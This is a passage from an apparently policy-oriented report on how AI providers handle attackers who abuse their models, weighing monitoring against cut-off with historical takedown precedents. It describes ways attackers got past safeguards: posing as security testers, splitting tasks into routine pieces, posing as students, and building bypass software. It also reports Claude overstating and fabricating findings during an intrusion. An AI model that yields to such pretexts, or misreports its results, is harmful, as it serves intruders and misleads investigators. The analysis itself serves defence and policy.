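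Facebook made an exception for immediate risks to safety. If someone was trying to get into an account to find out where its owner was, and the owner might be in physical danger, the team acted at once and warned the owner. A break-in in progress is more like this than like a network of fake pages, because another week of propaganda may not matter much, but a company can't undo the theft of its customer database.

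### Ten days with GTG-1002

The Chinese state-sponsored campaign of September 2025 shows how a provider investigates an attack that is still going on. The intruders directed agents running on Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. This worked for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September.

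The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. During that time it banned accounts "as they were identified", notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

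These agents can do a lot in ten days. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude took two to six hours to log in with stolen credentials, extract the data, and sort it by its value to the spies. A person then reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes. At the slowest of those speeds, one agent working around the clock could do this nearly 40 times in ten days.

Anthropic doesn't say how much the group did after the company detected it. It doesn't give the number of accounts or the dates of the bans and intrusions, so it is unclear whether any of the confirmed break-ins happened during the ten days. The phrase "as they were identified" could also mean either when an account first looked suspicious or when investigators tied it to the group, which might have been days later.

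The most natural reading is that Anthropic didn't knowingly leave any of the group's accounts running, since Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that it banned the relevant accounts when it discovered the attack. If so, GTG-1002 is not a case of monitored service. It is some evidence that monitored service isn't needed, because Anthropic mapped a large campaign while cutting it off.

Banning accounts one by one alerts the operators while they still have others. Meta's *Security* describes taking down each network of accounts as a whole to make it harder for the operators to come back. That requires leaving some known accounts open until investigators have found the rest.

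### When the provider is the main victim

Anthropic's handling of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, may have been closer to monitored service. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own model. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic detected this while it was still happening, before MiniMax released the model, which gave Anthropic "unprecedented visibility" into such a campaign, from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

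Anthropic doesn't say how long it left the accounts open after detecting them, or whether it did so on purpose. It could have found the switch to the new model in its logs afterwards. If it did choose to watch, that is much easier to defend than watching a break-in, because most of the immediate harm fell on Anthropic. A company can reasonably let someone copy a bit more of its own product to catch them, but it has no right to let an intruder take more of a hospital's patient records for the same purpose.

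Companies that copy Claude often buy access from proxy services, which replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to a particular organisation, so that it can act against all of them together instead of banning them individually.

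Investigating a campaign takes time, and some suspicious accounts presumably stay open meanwhile. But Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts once it is confident they belong to a distillation campaign, so it may not leave any confirmed account open. It attributed the MiniMax campaign using request metadata and clues about the infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. A provider can do most of this with records it already has.

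Even a well-understood opponent can be hard to keep out. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that MiniMax had built its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose is to harvest users' exchanges with them. Anthropic doesn't say when the service started, so it's unclear whether MiniMax built it in response to getting caught.

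### The argument for watching

The argument for continuing to serve an attacker while monitoring them rests on three premises. If cut off, the attacker will return through an account the provider doesn't know about. Monitoring will reveal accounts, tools and victims that the provider could not otherwise find. The provider can use what it learns to prevent more harm than it allows by waiting.

Attackers do return, as the Alibaba operators did when they moved to a second pool of accounts. But Anthropic noticed that move, and returning attackers often reuse material that a provider can recognise. The Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions would probably load the same files into a new account. After banning that group's accounts, Anthropic added monitoring to find related activity. Malware with fixed prompts is even easier to spot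 when it appears under another API key. A provider is most likely to lose track of a skilled group that changes its tools and instructions along with its accounts. Nobody knows how often such groups return, because providers can't count the ones they miss.

How much a provider learns by keeping an account open depends on how the attacker uses the model. An agent session may reveal something new every hour, such as the intruder's next target, a server or a piece of malware. PROMPTSTEAL uses two fixed prompts, so the provider would learn almost nothing new except the infected computers' network addresses, which it can often get from failed requests after revoking the key.

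Agent sessions can also mislead the people who read them. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that didn't work. An investigator who trusted its summaries without checking them might warn a company about a breach that never happened, or spend a day tracing information that was already public.

If a provider keeps serving an intruder and then discovers a new victim, the intruder may have got into that victim's network only because of the answers it received in the meantime. In that case, identifying the victim helps to repair harm that the provider could have prevented, so it shouldn't count as a benefit of watching.

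### Does it prevent more harm than it permits?

A provider should watch only if the harm prevented by what continued service alone reveals is greater than the extra harm per day multiplied by the number of days:

*V* > *h* × *d*

Here *V* excludes anything the provider could learn from its logs, from failed requests or from other companies. The extra harm, *h*, is the harm the attacker does with the model minus the harm they would do after losing access to it.

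Suppose an intruder breaks into three organisations a day with the model's help and would manage one a day without it, so *h* is two break-ins a day. The provider thinks that watching for five days would expose the intruder's remaining servers, and that the authorities could use this to prevent 15 later break-ins. Those five days would allow ten extra break-ins, so watching seems worthwhile if it is the only way to prevent the 15. If the logs already contain enough to prevent nine of them, continued service would prevent only six more while allowing ten, and the provider should cut off access.

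Warning the targets can change whether it is worth continuing to watch. If the provider can see whom the intruder is scanning and warns them, and half of the break-ins fail as a result, *h* falls from two to one. Five days of watching then permits five extra break-ins, fewer than the six it prevents.

That doesn't make five days the right length, though, because an investigator usually learns most at the start. Suppose the six prevented break-ins are spread like this:

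| Day of watching | Later break-ins prevented by what the provider learns that day | Extra break-ins permitted that day | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | +2.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | +1 |

The provider does best by stopping after two days. If it followed Facebook's practice of waiting until it was learning little, it might continue until the fifth day and lose more than half the benefit. Without the warnings, only the first day of serving the attacker would be worthwhile, because that day prevents three break-ins and permits two.

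Warnings can also alert the intruder. If there is a one-in-three chance that this leads the intruder to replace the servers before the authorities can act, five days of watching would prevent an expected four break-ins instead of six, which is fewer than the five it permits. Two days would still be worthwhile, but only just, preventing three break-ins and permitting two.

The provider can see at least some of the harm from continuing to serve an attacker, but the benefit depends on guesses about what the attacker will reveal and whether anyone will act on it in time. Investigators are also likely to overestimate the value of learning more, because learning more is their job. A provider should therefore keep serving an attacker only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a wide margin, and it should have to justify that decision again each day.

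### What is already in the logs

The Iranian group that revealed its server's address and encryption key in a script it showed Gemini shows why *V* is often smaller than it looks. The group, which Google Threat Intelligence Group calls TEMP.Zagros and others call MuddyWater, was moving from public hacking tools to its own malware. When Gemini refused to help, the group's operators pretended to be students working on a final university project or said they were writing a paper.

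Google had the address and the key as soon as the script arrived, so it didn't need another answer from Gemini to get them. Google doesn't say how long it waited before disabling the group's accounts. Keeping them open might have revealed a second server, but it might also have given the group working malware.

Other attackers have been just as careless. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, several access tokens for Telegram bots, and a proxy with the password written into its settings. Each request normally includes the conversation so far, so a single request late in an intrusion may contain hours of commands and results. A provider that finds an attack on its fifth day should read the requests from the first four days before deciding to keep serving the attacker to learn more.

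If the customer has zero data retention, the provider may have much less in its logs to read, so watching would reveal more that it couldn't learn any other way. But OpenAI couldn't secretly start keeping such a customer's logs, because it promises advance notice.

### Ten months of watching an intruder

The classic example of leaving an intruder alone comes from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. In August 1986, its accounting software found an account with no billing address, and the staff realised that someone had broken in. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how they kept the laboratory's computers open to the intruder for ten months while they traced the connection. During that time, they watched the intruder attack about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30.

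Printers attached to the incoming lines recorded nearly every keystroke, and the intruder couldn't detect them. An alarm paged an operator whenever the intruder logged in. If the intruder began deleting files, the operator could cut the connection. If the intruder seemed to be entering a sensitive computer or downloading sensitive files, the operator could add noise to the line that looked like an ordinary network fault.

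The staff also warned the managers of the computers under attack, except where the FBI or the military did so. Most managers immediately shut the intruder out, but a few left their systems open to help. The intruder still kept returning to the Berkeley laboratory, perhaps because it seemed like a safe place to work from when everyone else had noticed the break-ins. This is some evidence that warning victims need not ruin an investigation.

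The intruder's connections were too short for telephone technicians in Germany to trace to a particular line. So Stoll's team created fake files about military research, and the intruder spent more than an hour reading them while the technicians finished the trace. By the time Stoll published the article, the authorities had caught some suspects.

Stoll asked whether staying open had made the laboratory "a party to [the intruder's] attacks elsewhere", and possibly legally responsible for the damage. He argued in defence that closing the laboratory's computers would hardly have reduced the intruder's access to the military network, but would have stopped the laboratory from seeing what the intruder was doing. In the terms of the test, *h* was small and *V* was large. Few of the victims would have noticed by themselves. Of the hundreds of sites the intruder tried to enter, only five contacted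 the laboratory about an attempted break-in.

A model provider would struggle to make the same defence. The Berkeley laboratory gave its intruder a route to other computers, but other routes existed. A provider whose model runs the intrusion supplies much of the labour, so cutting off access may slow the attack considerably. Stoll's intruder also worked slowly enough for a person with a pager to intervene, getting into about three computers a month. The ShinyHunters affiliate who used AI agents took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and GTG-1002's agents made several requests a second at their peak, too many for an operator to read as they arrived and decide which to let through.

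### Police who ran criminal services

Police have gone further and run criminal services themselves. In June 2017, German police arrested two men suspected of running Hansa, an online drug market, and Dutch police secretly took over the site. They ran it for 27 days, during which users made about 27,000 transactions. WIRED's *Operation Bayonet* reports that the police obtained some data on 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 home addresses, and seized 1,200 bitcoins. By March 2018 they had arrested a dozen of the top sellers.

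While the Dutch police were running Hansa, the FBI shut down AlphaBay, a much larger market. TNO's *Dark Web Solutions* explains that the two agencies expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa. So many did that the Dutch police temporarily closed registration. Petra Haandrikman, the team's leader, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that they were trying to keep up with the orders so that they could tell police abroad about large shipments. A Dutch prosecutor quoted in NL Times' *Dutch police takes down international dark web market* (2017) said the police closed the site once they had gathered enough information.

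The police got most of their information by doing more than watching. They had already copied the servers' records of every past transaction and message, but the users had used false names. To identify them, the police changed the site so that it saved passwords and the full text of messages, and recorded where sellers had taken their photographs. They also gave sellers a file that revealed the seller's network address when opened, and 64 sellers opened it.

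A provider that only keeps answering an attacker gets nothing like this. To match it, the provider would have to plant something in the model's answers that reports back, such as tracking code in a script. That would be a deceptive response, and the code might run on a victim's computer instead of the attacker's.

The police let every drug except fentanyl, a very strong opioid, stay on sale. Gert Ras, who headed the Dutch unit, defended this by saying that the sales "would have taken place anyway" on another market, which implies that *h* was close to zero. This is plausible for many of the sales but less convincing for all of them, because Ras also told WIRED that the quality of service had improved under the police. Even the fentanyl ban seems to have come only a few days before the site closed, and Haandrikman said that one of Hansa's moderators, not the police, started the discussion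 that led to it.

It is also unclear how much lasting harm the operation prevented. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found that sellers who fled Hansa were less likely to reappear on other markets under recognisable names than those who fled AlphaBay. Nicolas Christin, who studies these markets at Carnegie Mellon University, told WIRED that the operation had caused a lot of upheaval in the short term, but that he didn't know whether it had lasted.

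The hardest case is Playpen, a site for sharing images of child sexual abuse. The FBI arrested its main administrator and ran a copy of the site on a government server from 20 February to 4 March 2015, according to midpage's *United States v. Anzalone* (2016). The visitors used Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, so seizing the server wasn't enough to identify them. Meanwhile, the FBI used a program to collect identifying details from visitors' computers and obtained about 1,300 network addresses (IBTimes UK's *FBI running child porn website to catch users was not 'outrageous' behaviour*).

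The U.S. Department of Justice counts at least 350 arrests in the United States from the investigation, along with the prosecution of 51 alleged hands-on abusers. Investigators identified or rescued 55 American children and at least 186 children in other countries. Some of these results may not have depended on running the site for two weeks, but it is hard to see how the FBI could have found most of the visitors otherwise.

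The harm was serious too. In *United States v. Anzalone*, the court found that the links to abuse material had mostly stayed accessible and that users had clicked on 67,000 different links during the two weeks. Joh objects in *The Government Shouldn’t Distribute Child Pornography. Period* that people could copy more than 23,000 images endlessly, beyond the FBI's control. The children in those images could not consent, and many gained nothing from the arrests. Judges nevertheless let the prosecutions continue. Techdirt's *Judge Says FBI's Child Porn Investigation Bordered On 'Outrageous'* (2016) reports that one federal court in Washington State found parts of the FBI's conduct troubling but suppressed none of the evidence.

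The FBI's operation of Playpen is the strongest evidence that running a harmful service can prevent terrible harm. But the FBI could get warrants, search homes and arrest people who were abusing children. A model provider that learns an intruder's name can only pass it on and hope that somebody acts, so the same information is less useful to it. If the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service, any police force the provider tells may be unable to act.

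### Responsibility for harm one allows

NIST, the US standards agency, warned against this kind of waiting in 2012, in Revision 2 of its guide to handling security incidents. NIST accepted that some organisations redirect an intruder to a sandbox, a closed-off system where they can watch without putting anything else at risk. It told them to consult their lawyers first and not to monitor intruders in any other way. It said that an organisation that knowingly lets a break-in continue may be liable if the intruder uses the compromised system to attack others.

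Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that guide in April 2025 and is less absolute. It tells organisations to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker. It still advises consulting lawyers before using a sandbox and warns that an intruder could get into other systems during the delay. But its passage on sandboxes no longer includes the sentence about liability or the rule against other kinds of monitoring.

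The risk of liability may remain despite the change. Revision 3 omits much of the older guide's practical detail because NIST decided it could no longer keep such detail current in a single document. Both versions are guidance, mainly for organisations dealing with intruders in their own systems, and neither covers what the law requires of a model provider.

The reasoning behind the old warning still applies fairly well. A provider that knowingly serves an intruder resembles an organisation whose compromised computer is being used to attack others. The provider usually has no sandbox, because it doesn't control the machines where the commands run. If anything, the provider is more involved, because its model writes the intruder's next command, while the organisation only lets the intruder pass through its computer.

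One can reply that only the total harm matters. If watching permits two break-ins and prevents four, refusing to watch leaves two more organisations worse off, and a provider that refuses only because it doesn't want to be complicit is putting its conscience ahead of those organisations. This is a serious argument, and it would be decisive if the provider could be sure of these numbers and had no other way to help.

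But the two organisations that suffer the break-ins don't get the benefits of watching. Suppose one is a clinic that loses its patients' records. The provider saw the intruder preparing the theft and could have stopped its own model from helping, or telephoned the clinic. Instead it used the clinic, without asking it, to learn about the intruder. The provider also gets better classifiers and an interesting report to publish, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether the clinic's loss was worth it. Dutch police at least had a duty to report every transaction on Hansa to Europol, the European police agency. A provider watching an intruder on its own initiative may answer to nobody outside the company. The law may treat it differently if it acts for the police.

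The victim's consent would remove much of the objection. A company's security staff might prefer to let an intruder explore a decoy or a closed-off part of the network while they protect the rest. Some of the managers Stoll contacted similarly left their systems open. If the security staff ask the provider to keep the account running for another day, the harm falls on people who have agreed to it and can limit it. The decoy or closed-off area would also give the provider a sandbox, which it normally lacks.

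One victim cannot consent on behalf of the others, however, and GTG-1002 was attacking about 30 organisations. A provider with permission from one of them would have to refuse every request aimed at the rest, and the attacker would soon notice that the model worked against only one target.

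## What takedowns of botnets and criminal services teach

Model providers have been cutting off attackers for only a few years and publish little about what happens afterwards. Police, courts and internet companies have been shutting down criminal infrastructure for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Many of these takedowns targeted botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The infected computers regularly get instructions from a command-and-control server, much as PROMPTSTEAL gets them from a model. Seizing or disconnecting that server cuts the computers off from the criminals but leaves the malware in place. Investigators can also take over the address that the malware contacts and redirect the infected computers to a harmless server. This technique, called sinkholing,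 also helps them locate victims, because each computer reveals its network address when it connects.

### Disconnecting the attackers' host

In 2008, McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who ran botnets, fake pharmacies and sites with images of child sexual abuse. Complaints to the company achieved little. The Washington Post then showed what it had found to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both decided to drop it. McColo went offline on 11 November. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and worldwide spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

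Clayton notes that the drop was temporary, citing a Google report from the following March. eWeek's *Spam* reports that Symantec, a security company, was again seeing as much spam as before. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, pointed out that the gangs would have to infect many more computers with malware that didn't depend on McColo. It also assumed that the disconnection had sidelined any police investigations of McColo's customers.

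Clayton studied the email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the disconnection, the provider had rejected 900,000 emails sent to nonexistent addresses. Afterwards it rejected only about 50,000 a day, 94% fewer. Headline figures put the drop in total spam at just over 60%, so the botnets that lost their servers had apparently been unusually easy to detect. Cloudmark, a spam-filtering company quoted by The Register (2008), argued that the shutdown had hit mediocre spammers and left the biggest ones unaffected, though most security firms disagreed.

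A model provider could misread its own results in the same way. If it bans the attackers its classifiers detect most easily, the number of flags will fall by more than the number of attacks.

### Sending commands to infected computers

Coreflood was malware that recorded keystrokes and stole bank logins. Over nearly a decade it infected more than two million computers, hundreds of thousands of which were still part of the botnet in April 2011. Seizing its servers would not have been enough. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that Coreflood kept collecting passwords when its server failed to respond.

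The US government sued 13 unnamed defendants over the Coreflood botnet, seized five servers and 29 domain names under warrants, and obtained a court order to run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States connected for instructions, a substitute server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that this worked because the malware was old and didn't check who was sending its commands. The criminals had built in a remote shutdown command, so the authorities didn't have to invent one.

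The operation had strict limits. The stop command lasted only until Coreflood next started, and owners could opt out. The government promised not to store or use anything the computers sent except their network addresses, the port and the time, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011). The government planned to uninstall Coreflood only from the computers of victims who had agreed in writing.

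Between 13 and 22 April, the number of signals from computers infected with Coreflood fell by nearly 90% in the United States and more than 75% abroad, where the authorities sent no stop commands. In *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the US government reports these figures and cites the difference as evidence that the court order worked, but it also says that more American victims had received warnings by then. Most of the decline probably didn't depend on the stop command, since Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere without its servers, which allowed antivirus companies to catch up with it.

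The command mainly helped by preventing theft while people cleaned their computers. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, hospital staff could concentrate on investigating and repairing the damage instead of rushing to stop data leaks.

Returning an error to PROMPTSTEAL would protect the victim as well as a disabling command would, because the malware can't collect anything without the model's output. That makes Coreflood a weaker precedent for sending such a command, since Coreflood kept stealing data when its servers didn't respond.

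Ten years later, police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread through email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet servers in their own countries with a file they had made, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed. German police used the same infrastructure to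 deliver a module that uninstalled Emotet itself on 25 April, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021).

Emotet returned in November, about ten months after the takedown. TrickBot, another botnet, was installing Emotet on computers it had already infected (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021)). The new version was still small and wasn't yet sending spam. Emotet had installed TrickBot in the past, so police may have removed Emotet from some of these computers in April but left TrickBot, which could then reinstall it.

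Ten months is a long interruption for a botnet takedown. US authorities later used a similar file against the Qakbot botnet, according to the US Department of Justice. But the police controlled Emotet's servers and could use its update system. A provider that got PROMPTSTEAL to delete itself would have neither advantage.

### Five million innocent names

No-IP lets people reach a home computer or security camera under a fixed name even when its network address changes. Criminals used it to keep track of infected computers. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company would identify the malicious traffic and route it to a sinkhole. Microsoft told the judge it would forward the rest. Microsoft had sued without telling No-IP, so the judge heard only Microsoft's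 side.

When Microsoft took over on 30 June, its servers failed to handle the traffic. Nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). The digital rights group EFF said Microsoft was after just over 18,000 malicious names, about 0.4% of the number that stopped working. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that only about 2,000 of those malicious names were still active.

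*No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that No-IP had all its domains back by 3 July, but the last users waited nearly a week to get back online. Microsoft blamed a technical error and accepted that No-IP hadn't knowingly helped the criminals.

Microsoft and No-IP disagreed about whether the seizure had been necessary. Microsoft had told the court that No-IP consistently failed to deal with abuse despite numerous reports. No-IP replied that a quick email or phone call to its abuse team would have been enough. In the settlement, Microsoft said that No-IP had missed some malware but took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence. This supports No-IP's claim, although No-IP had a strong reason to cooperate after losing its domains.

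A model provider could make the same mistake with a reseller. Suppose a reseller has 5,000 customers and 20 of them, the same 0.4%, are attackers. Closing the reseller's account would also cut off the other 4,980. Unless the reseller seems to be involved, the provider should tell it about the attackers and give it a short deadline to remove them. Meanwhile, the provider should block any malicious requests it can recognise. EFF also advised companies to make sure they can handle the traffic before they take over a service. A provider that plans to filter every request from a large reseller should likewise test the filter at full volume first.

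### How long a takedown lasts

The best measurements of takedowns concern websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. These sites, called booters, charge as little as a few dollars a month and require almost no skill to use. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt school exams or knock opponents out of online games.

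In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 booter sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet service providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. According to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), one booter's operators had already registered a spare address, and their replacement site entered a list of the million most popular websites within three days. The FBI had seized the booters' websites, but the misconfigured servers that booters use to amplify attacks were probably still online.

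A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters it could reach. A second wave took 13 more domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of attack records from four sources. Two were networks of honeypots that imitate the misconfigured servers, one was the network-monitoring company NETSCOUT, and the last was the booters' own published attack counts, which the researchers collected weekly.

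Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the researchers used a regression model to estimate how far the counts fell below what the season and longer-term trend would predict. In this kind of model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*^*b*. For the honeypot network Hopscotch, *b* was −0.4991, which means a drop of about 39%. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives:

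| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after it | Drop after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1% (not statistically significant) |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

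UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and booters are best known for UDP attacks. The number of TCP attacks fell by a fifth, but nearly all of that drop disappears after adjusting for season and trend. The estimates are rough because the data include only one earlier Christmas for comparison. Vu and colleagues put the overall drop at 20% to 40% and warn that the takedown itself may have caused less than that.

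The first wave of takedowns had an effect for about six weeks at most. Of the 48 booters (DDoS-for-hire services) taken down, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 affected booters came back in a median of 42 hours, and the researchers found no clear effect on the number of attacks.

Booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) that returned after the takedowns had only 10% to 20% of their earlier traffic, but the number of attacks still recovered. Smaller booters had opened in the meantime, and two large ones that survived both waves of takedowns accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks. If a provider bans a group and then sees less of it, other attackers may have taken its place.

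The seized domains led to a page run by the researchers, so they could see who was still trying to visit. About a quarter of the 653,000 network addresses visited more than one seized booter, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives. Some booters also sold attacks through APIs, and the number of users sending automated requests to the seized ones fell from over 1,200 a day to around 100 within a week. But one API key was later used to send about 500 requests a day for a month and a half, apparently because its owner hadn't noticed that the requests were failing. A model provider that revokes a key may likewise log failed requests for weeks, although the most attentive attackers will soon stop sending them.

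The police also tried to make customers feel less safe. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that warned people after they registered. Unlike the Dutch police who ran Hansa, the NCA cared more about making customers distrust the market than about gathering evidence. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after about a week. An earlier NCA campaign seems to have been more effective. It used search adverts to tell people that DDoS attacks are illegal, and it cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the adverts stopped.

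Unskilled customers who wrongly believe that booters are legal may be easy to deter. A provider should expect warnings to have much less effect on a spy or professional extortionist, who already knows that break-ins are illegal.

Police were still taking down booters in 2026. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists press reports from April on the seizure of 53 more domains and on European police emailing 75,000 people to ask them to stop. The Cambridge researchers involved in the 2025 study don't expect takedowns to eliminate booters. They argue in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) that reducing booters to niche services for committed criminals would be a success.

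### Storm-2139

The closest precedent involving model access is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' API keys exposed on public websites and used them to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The group built software to get around the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images. Users created thousands of such images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

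*Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* (Masada) explains that Microsoft revoked the group's access when it discovered the abuse. Microsoft then sued ten unidentified people in Virginia on 19 December 2024, and a judge authorised the seizure of a website central to the operation (Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024)). Microsoft could stop serving the group without a judge's permission, but it needed permission to take over a website that belonged to somebody else, where it hoped to find evidence about who ran the business and how they made money.

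In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that members of the group reacted to the seizure and the court papers by speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, blaming one another, and posting personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. Some suspected members also emailed the lawyers to accuse others.

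Microsoft takes this reaction as evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The emails probably helped its investigation, and a group whose members inform on one another is harder to run. But Microsoft doesn't report how much abuse occurred before and after the seizure. Discussion in the booters' chat channels also fell for two months after the first wave, but attacks recovered sooner.

The group could also turn to other companies' models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), one defendant had software for using Google's cloud service with what appeared to be stolen keys, and two others had versions that worked with several companies' AI services. Revoking the Azure keys couldn't stop the group from using those services. The complaint also describes three users who gained unlawful access but didn't appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A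 filter that looked only for harmful images would have missed them, even though they were using stolen keys.

### Where the comparison holds

A model provider owns the service the attacker is abusing, so it can usually cut off the attacker within minutes and without a court order. That makes it more like the companies that disconnected McColo than the police who took over Coreflood. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. Court approval isn't always much of a check, as No-IP discovered, but the Coreflood order at least required the government to set out its plan and report the results to a judge.

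Because the provider can act faster than police, modest effects are also more worthwhile. A 30% drop in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents about as many attacks as a complete shutdown lasting 1.8 weeks. That is a poor return on an operation that takes police in several countries months to prepare, but it would be an excellent return on a ban that takes an investigator an afternoon and that the provider can repeat the next week. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit describes its takedowns as "often continuous, not one-and-done".

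Attackers can often replace a model more easily than a botnet. Spammers who lost contact with their infected computers when McColo was disconnected had to infect new ones, which took time and risked detection. An intruder directing an agent can switch models, so a ban may be effective for only hours, compared with the six weeks for booters. Malware with fixed keys and a fixed provider is more like an old botnet, because its makers have to reach every infected computer to repair it.

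The booters' return times suggest that a provider should watch most closely in the first day after it cuts off an attacker. Of the booters that returned after the first wave of takedowns, half did so within a day, and some in the second wave took only about an hour. An attacker with spare API keys could return even faster. The provider should have its searches for the same prompts, tools and servers ready before it revokes the first key, and keep running them for at least several weeks. If the attacker used stolen keys, the provider should also check the owners' replacement keys, in case the thief steals those too.

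## What the law permits and requires

Cutting off access raises few legal problems, because a provider's terms normally let it suspend customers who break them. A mistaken suspension may lead to a contract dispute, but rarely to more serious legal trouble. The law is much less clear about reading an attacker's traffic, sharing it with others, continuing to help the attacker, or sending false commands. Several of the main American statutes date from the 1980s, when lawmakers were thinking of telephone calls and early email, and courts have rarely applied them to model providers.

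### May the provider read and keep the traffic?

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. The exceptions, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), cover most of what a model provider does. A provider's staff may intercept and use messages in the normal course of their work if doing so is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". Looking for attackers fits this exception fairly well, since attackers break the provider's terms, and those with stolen keys use the service without permission. The same provision restricts random monitoring only by providers of "wire" communication, which means voice calls, so it doesn't stop a model provider from scanning every text request.

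The Act also lets someone record a communication they are a party to, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A model provider has a good claim to be a party, because the customer addresses the request to the provider and the provider's model writes the reply. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that for over 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end.

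The claim is weaker when another business puts the model inside its own product. A customer who types into a shop's chatbot may think only the shop receives the messages. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. According to the law firm Jones Walker, courts there have split over how to treat companies that supply chatbots to other businesses. Some judges treat the supplier as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder the shop owns. Others treat it as an eavesdropper if it is able to use the conversations for its own purposes. A provider that studies conversations to improve its classifiers might count as an eavesdropper under the second approach. The shop can reduce the risk by telling its customers who else processes their messages.

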